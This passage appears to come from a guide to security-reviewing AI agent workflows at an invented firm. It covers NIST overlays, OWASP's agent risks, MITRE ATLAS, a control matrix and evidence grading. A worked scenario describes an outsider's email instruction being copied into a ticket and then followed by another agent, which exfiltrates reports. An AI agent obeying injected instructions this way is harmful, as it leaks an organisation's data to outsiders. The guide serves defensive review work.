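NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay adapts it to one kind of system by selecting and modifying controls and adding guidance. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes planned overlays for single agents and for systems of several agents that coordinate. These overlays could save the example firm much of the work of stage 5, but neither is ready.

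NIST planned to issue the first public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and then to work through the use cases one at a time. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still lists both agent overlays as proposed use cases. Its only overlay text is an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score credit applications. The same update renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, because an executive order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not restrict the overlays to more advanced systems.

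NIST has made more progress on identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) introduces ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, along with minimal, temporary access and a record it cannot alter. NIST accepts that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle, so a reviewer should not fail a workflow just for missing one.

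### OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS

OWASP, a community project on software security, published a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the risks reflect the experience of early adopters, but their announcement names an incident for only six of them. The list is most useful as a cross-check after reviewers have written their own scenarios.

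| OWASP risk | Where the example firm's first draft covers it (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Injected text in B, C and D |
| 2. Tool misuse | Approval of outgoing email in D |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Read-only token in B |
| 4. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Records of skills and MCP servers |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Sandboxes in A, C and E; missing in B |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Not covered |
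| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Not covered |
| 8. Cascading failures | Not covered |
| 9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents | Partly, through the review of patches in B |
| 10. Rogue agents | The stopping procedure |

The fifth risk is the closest to sandboxing. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines it as agents generating or running unsafe code "without proper isolation or review". The three gaps in the table all concern things that pass from one run or agent to another, which a team can easily miss if it reviews one workflow at a time.

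MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques against AI systems that is more detailed than OWASP's list. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) includes techniques such as collecting credentials from an agent's configuration and sending data out through the agent's own tools. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, and describes a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. ATLAS now changes every month, so the reviewers should note the version they used.

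In February, MITRE (2026) used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight, and find the techniques that attackers depend on. A control against one of these techniques can block several attacks. The example firm can do a smaller version of this analysis by counting how many of its scenarios each proposed control would stop.

Neither list is complete. The six agencies warn that ATLAS and OWASP's older list for language models focus on the models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's newer list and the recent additions to ATLAS partly address this problem, but both still depend on people finding and reporting attacks.

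### Advice and binding rules

All these documents are advice. NIST states that organisations are not required to use its overlays. The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, and the joint guidance carries a disclaimer that it isn't legal advice. Binding duties come from laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, from industry regulators and from contracts. A contract can make advice binding, for example if a customer requires its suppliers to follow NIST's controls.

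The scope document should list binding duties separately from advice, with the name of the lawyer who confirmed them. This matters most at the end of the review, because an executive can accept the risk of departing from advice, but signing a risk acceptance doesn't release the firm from a law or a contract.

### The control matrix

The control matrix combines stages 4 to 6. Each row starts with a claim that a test could prove false, such as "code in the sandbox can contact only the order service". "The sandbox is secure" is too vague to test. All details are invented, and the dates are in 2026.

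| Claim | Threat | Control | Evidence | Test date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1. Agents' code cannot read login keys | A hostile package copies the keys | The product's own sandbox | Settings in force: sandbox off on 38 of 152 known installations | 1 December | Head of developer tools |
| B1. The test command cannot read pipeline passwords | Injected text in a failing test | None yet | Failed: test code read a dummy password on the build server | 2 December | Head of build engineering |
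| B2. The agent cannot change the repository | The same | Read-only token | Passed: the code-hosting service refused a change | 2 December | Head of build engineering |
| C1. Code can contact only the order service | A customer's file makes the script upload data | Proxy and fixed list of names | Passed, but the sandbox image changed in October | 14 September | Lead application engineer |
| D1. Other customers' code cannot reach the firm's data | A hostile customer of the same vendor | The vendor's sandbox | The vendor's statement | None | Sales operations manager |
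| D2. No email leaves without a person's approval | Injected text in incoming email | Approval queue | Passed: a dummy message stayed in the queue | 3 December | Sales operations manager |
| E1. Code can reach only the services it needs | Hostile code queries internal systems | None yet | Failed: the old reporting service answered | 3 December | Head of platform engineering |
| E2. Staff can cut off an agent within 5 minutes | A hostile run continues after detection | Broker and stopping procedure | Passed: a dummy agent lost access in 4 minutes | 4 December | Head of platform engineering |

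The owner is the person who has to act if the evidence fails or goes out of date. The owner should be one person, because members of a team may each assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

### Grading the evidence

| Grade | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement from the vendor or the builder | Whether it is true, and whether it applies to the version in use |
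| 2 | An independent assessor's report on the product | Whether the firm's settings match those the assessor examined |
| 3 | The settings in force on the deployed system | Whether the product enforces them |
| 4 | A test on a copy with the same configuration | Whether the copy differs in some way that matters |
| 5 | A test on the deployed system, with a check that the test itself works | Whether an action outside the test would succeed |

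An agent's own account of what it did gets no grade.

The grades rank evidence for the same simple claim, but they don't measure the effort put into a test. Two weeks of attacks by specialists on a copy may reveal more than a script that tries one action on the real system.

Evidence also goes out of date. The September test of claim C1 was grade 5 evidence at the time, but it was run on an image that the firm no longer uses. Until somebody repeats the test, the claim's only support is the current settings, which are grade 3 evidence.

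The six agencies caution that many evaluations of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions. This is a serious problem for claims about behaviour, such as "the model ignores injected instructions", but a smaller one for claims B1 and E1, which a fixed script can test without the model. Where possible, the firm should rely on claims that remain true whatever the model writes.

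### Hosted products the firm cannot inspect

For claim D1, the firm has only grade 1 evidence and no way to examine the vendor's servers. It can still ask for better evidence:

- Does our code share a kernel or a physical machine with another customer's code?
- Who last tested the isolation, on which version and with how much access? What did the testers find, and may we read their report?
- May we run harmless tests from inside our own account?
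- Which actions do you log, how soon do we receive the logs, and can we keep our own copy?
- How do we stop an agent and cancel its tokens at night, and who answers if that fails?
- Which other companies run the model or the code for you?
- Will you tell us before you change the model, the isolation or a default permission?

The answers about logs and responsibilities matter most after an incident. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop of more than 400 people stressed that responders need visibility into deployed systems, clear responsibilities across vendors and access to useful evidence. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026), an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, argues that NIST's advice leaves victims exposed. A customer of a hosted agent could easily become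 such a victim, so it should collect its own records from the sales system and the email server, which it may control even when it doesn't control the agent.

A specific "no" from a vendor is more useful than "we follow industry best practice", because the firm can plan around it. If the vendor won't answer, the reviewers should mark the control "unknown" and reduce what the agent can reach. The firm might turn off code steps, give the agent only the customer fields it needs, or move the task elsewhere.

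### A sample review of the example firm

Risk ranks decided which workflows the firm examined first, but each finding needs its own severity. The six agencies recommend classifying agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and the sample scale uses similar considerations:

- **Severe:** an outsider could start the attack today, and the firm could not undo most of the harm.
- **High:** an outsider could start the attack today, but the firm could undo most of the harm.
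- **Moderate:** the attack needs a second weakness, or the firm has a control but no current evidence for it.
- **Low:** the harm would be small in any case.

The invented review is dated 7 December 2026. Each deadline cell gives the date for the interim measure and then the date for the permanent repair.

| Finding | Severity and reasons | Interim measure | Permanent repair | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
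| A. 38 coding agents run without a sandbox | High. A hostile package could copy login keys, but the firm can replace keys, and source code is the main thing at risk | Require the sandbox through central settings, and suspend products that have none | A local microVM with a separate working copy | 14 December; 31 March 2027 |
| B. Generated code can read the pipeline's passwords | Severe. An outsider can supply the text, the job runs unattended, and one password opens a production database | Switch off repairs for outside contributions, and replace the passwords | A disposable virtual machine without passwords, and the controlling program outside it | 7 December; 22 January 2027 |
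| C. Nobody has tested the network limit on the new sandbox image | Moderate. The settings look right, but the test evidence is out of date | Run the network tests on the current image | Make the tests a condition of every release | 9 December; 15 January 2027 |
| D. An agent copies customers' emails into internal tickets as if staff had written them | Moderate. Outsiders can put instructions in an internal system, but another agent would have to act on them | Hold the tickets until a person has read them | A separate queue for outside text that no other agent can read | 11 December; 26 February 2027 |
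| E. Generated code can query the old reporting service and contact the internet | Moderate. The data is sensitive, but according to the workflow's record, no outside text reaches the agent | Block the reporting service with a network rule | A password on the service, and a short list of permitted destinations | 11 December; 26 February 2027 |

An interim measure should reduce the risk quickly, even if it is inconvenient. For finding B, developers lose automatic repairs on outside contributions for nearly seven weeks. This inconvenience also gives the owner a reason to finish the permanent fix.

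The tester, not the owner, should close each finding by repeating the test that revealed it. For B, this means trying again to read the dummy password, this time from the new virtual machine.

### How two moderate findings combine

Findings D and E are moderate because each attack needs a second weakness. Suppose the staff who use workflow E often ask its agent to summarise the week's tickets. The attack is then complete:

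1. An outsider sends the firm an email containing an instruction.
2. The agent in workflow D copies it into a ticket.
3. An employee asks the agent in workflow E for its weekly summary.
4. The agent follows the instruction and writes code that queries the old reporting service.
5. The code sends the reports to the outsider's server.

The outsider needs no login, and the firm cannot retrieve the reports, so the combined finding is severe. Averaging the two severity scores would hide this, because both are moderate. Workflow E's record is also wrong, because it lists only staff requests as inputs and omits the text that the ticket tool brings in.

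Real attacks have combined weaknesses in a similar way. MITRE (2026) describes an OpenClaw vulnerability that chained several server settings, so one click on a link could compromise the whole host.

To find such combinations, the reviewers can put the five diagrams on one page and follow every arrow from one workflow to another. For each moderate finding, they should write down what the attacker still lacks, then check whether any other finding supplies it. At the example firm, D supplies the outside text that E lacks.

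The combined finding needs its own owner and deadline. Otherwise the sales operations manager and the head of platform engineering will each see a moderate problem that can wait until 11 December. An executive with authority over both should bring the network rule for E forward to 7 December, because that rule blocks the route without disrupting the sales team. The firm should still fix D, because another agent might start reading the tickets.

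### Accepting remaining risk and granting exceptions

Some risk remains after every repair. In workflow C, for example, a malicious script could still hide a customer's own data in a chart. The head of customer services might accept this risk for a year because the data belongs to the customer who receives the chart and redrawing the image destroys many hidden messages. Whoever accepts a risk should record the possible harm in plain words, the reasons for accepting it, the remaining controls and the date the acceptance expires.

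The firm can record risks, their owners and the decisions about them in a risk register. The NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends incorporating these registers into the organisation's overall risk profile, so that senior leaders see technical risks alongside financial and legal ones. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a related practice for the most capable agents, in which work starts or resumes only when leadership is satisfied.

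An exception is a temporary departure from a required control. It also needs an expiry date, and the firm has to decide in advance what happens on that date. This invented exception applies to workflow A:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required control | Block the laptop's Docker socket |
| Exception | Six developers may use it |
| Reason | Their test suite doesn't yet run inside a microVM |
| Extra protection | Their laptops hold no production keys, and the agents open only the firm's own repositories |
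| Approved by | Chief technology officer |
| Expires | 29 January 2027 |
| At expiry | Central settings block the socket automatically |

An expired exception should trigger an automatic block, because people would soon learn to ignore a reminder. The block makes somebody ask for a renewal, and each renewal should need a more senior approver than the last. An exception the firm keeps renewing has become a permanent risk, so it belongs in the risk register.

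### Changes that trigger a new review

| Change | What an automatic check compares | What the reviewers repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The tools offered to the model and the approved list | The trace of execution paths for each new tool |
| Credentials | The scope of each token and its approved scope | Trust boundaries and threat scenarios, if the scope is wider |
| Model | The model's version and the approved version | Tests of the whole workflow, including injected instructions |
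| Sandbox version | The image's hash and the versions of the kernel and the product | All scripted tests of the sandbox |
| Data | The systems and types of data in the record | The risk rank, the threat scenarios and any acceptance of remaining risk |

A new model may use a weakness that the previous one never found, even if nothing else changes. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to design controls on the assumption that highly capable agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

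A near miss should also trigger a review of the control involved. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss roughly as an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their definition of a control incident covers only actions that nobody instructed, so it excludes actions caused by prompt injection. The example firm should use a broader definition, because injected instructions are among its main threats.

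The pipeline that releases a workflow can enforce much of this. It should stop the release unless:

- the current configuration matches the approved record
- the required sandbox tests have passed on this exact image
- each product is at or above its minimum version
- no exception has expired
- no severe finding is past its deadline.

If a check cannot run, the release should stop as well. The firm needs an emergency route for security fixes. For example, an executive could approve an exception to the checks for 72 hours (an invented period). Without an emergency route, engineers will probably bypass the checks the first time a fix is urgent.

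Vendors can change the hosted products in workflow D without the firm releasing anything, so these checks won't detect the changes. Workflow D therefore also needs a review on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months.

### Measuring progress

A percentage can improve simply because the firm chose a small denominator. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Narrow denominator | Better denominator |
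|---|---|---|
| Coding agents with a sandbox switched on | 114 of 152 known installations (75%) | 114 of an estimated 200 installations (57%) |
| Claims that passed a current test | 3 of 5 claims with a current test (60%) | 3 of all 8 claims in the matrix (38%) |
| Workflows reviewed | 5 of 5 known workflows (100%) | 5 of an unknown total, at least 5 |

The share of coding agent installations with a confirmed sandbox should be calculated from the estimated total, which includes installations the search probably missed. That total is 170 to 230, so the share is between about 50% and 67% if none of the missed installations is counted as sandboxed. Some of them may have a sandbox, but the measure should count only those the firm has confirmed.

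The choice of denominator also affects people's incentives. Suppose a new search finds 20 more installations, all without a sandbox. The sandboxed share of known installations falls from 75% to 66%, even though the firm is better informed. A manager with a target for that measure would have a reason not to search. The sandboxed share of the estimated total stays at 57%, provided the estimate does not change.

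The firm has no estimate of how many workflows exist, so it should report the number it has reviewed, not a percentage. It could also report how many new workflows each search finds. If that number stays close to zero while the searches cover new departments and platforms, the list is probably becoming more complete.

### A serious route that a completed checklist misses

Suppose the firm has repaired workflow B by the end of January. The test command runs in a disposable virtual machine with no passwords, the token is read-only, and a person reviews every patch. Both claims in the matrix have passed on the deployed system, and every item on the checklist is ticked.

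The diagram ended with the person who reviews the patch, but an approved patch becomes part of the main code. That night, the release job reruns all the tests on a different server, which holds the key for publishing the firm's software. If a hostile change to a test gets past the reviewer, it runs on that server, and an outsider who could no longer steal anything from the repair job might be able to publish software in the firm's name.

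The checklist's answers are all true, but they don't cover the release job. The review of workflow B ended at the patch, and the release job wasn't on the list of workflows because it runs no agent. Reviewing patches helps, but the reviewer was probably checking whether the repair worked, and may not know that the same test will later run where a publishing key is accessible.

The reviewers could have found this by following each output until the firm deletes it or it can no longer run as code. They could also have worked backwards from the worst outcome, such as "a customer installs software that we did not mean to publish", by listing everything that can cause a release and asking what could influence each item. The list would include the tests, which the agent in workflow B can influence because it writes tests. The six agencies recommend a method of this kind, System Theoretic Process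 Analysis, because many risks come from interactions between components that each work as intended.

The firm can fix this by splitting the release job. A machine without the signing key builds and tests the software in a sandbox, and a separate step signs the finished package without running any of the repository's code. The signing step should accept only a package built from the exact version of the code that a person approved. That package should also come from a clean build that ran no tests, since a hostile test could alter the package before the firm signs it.
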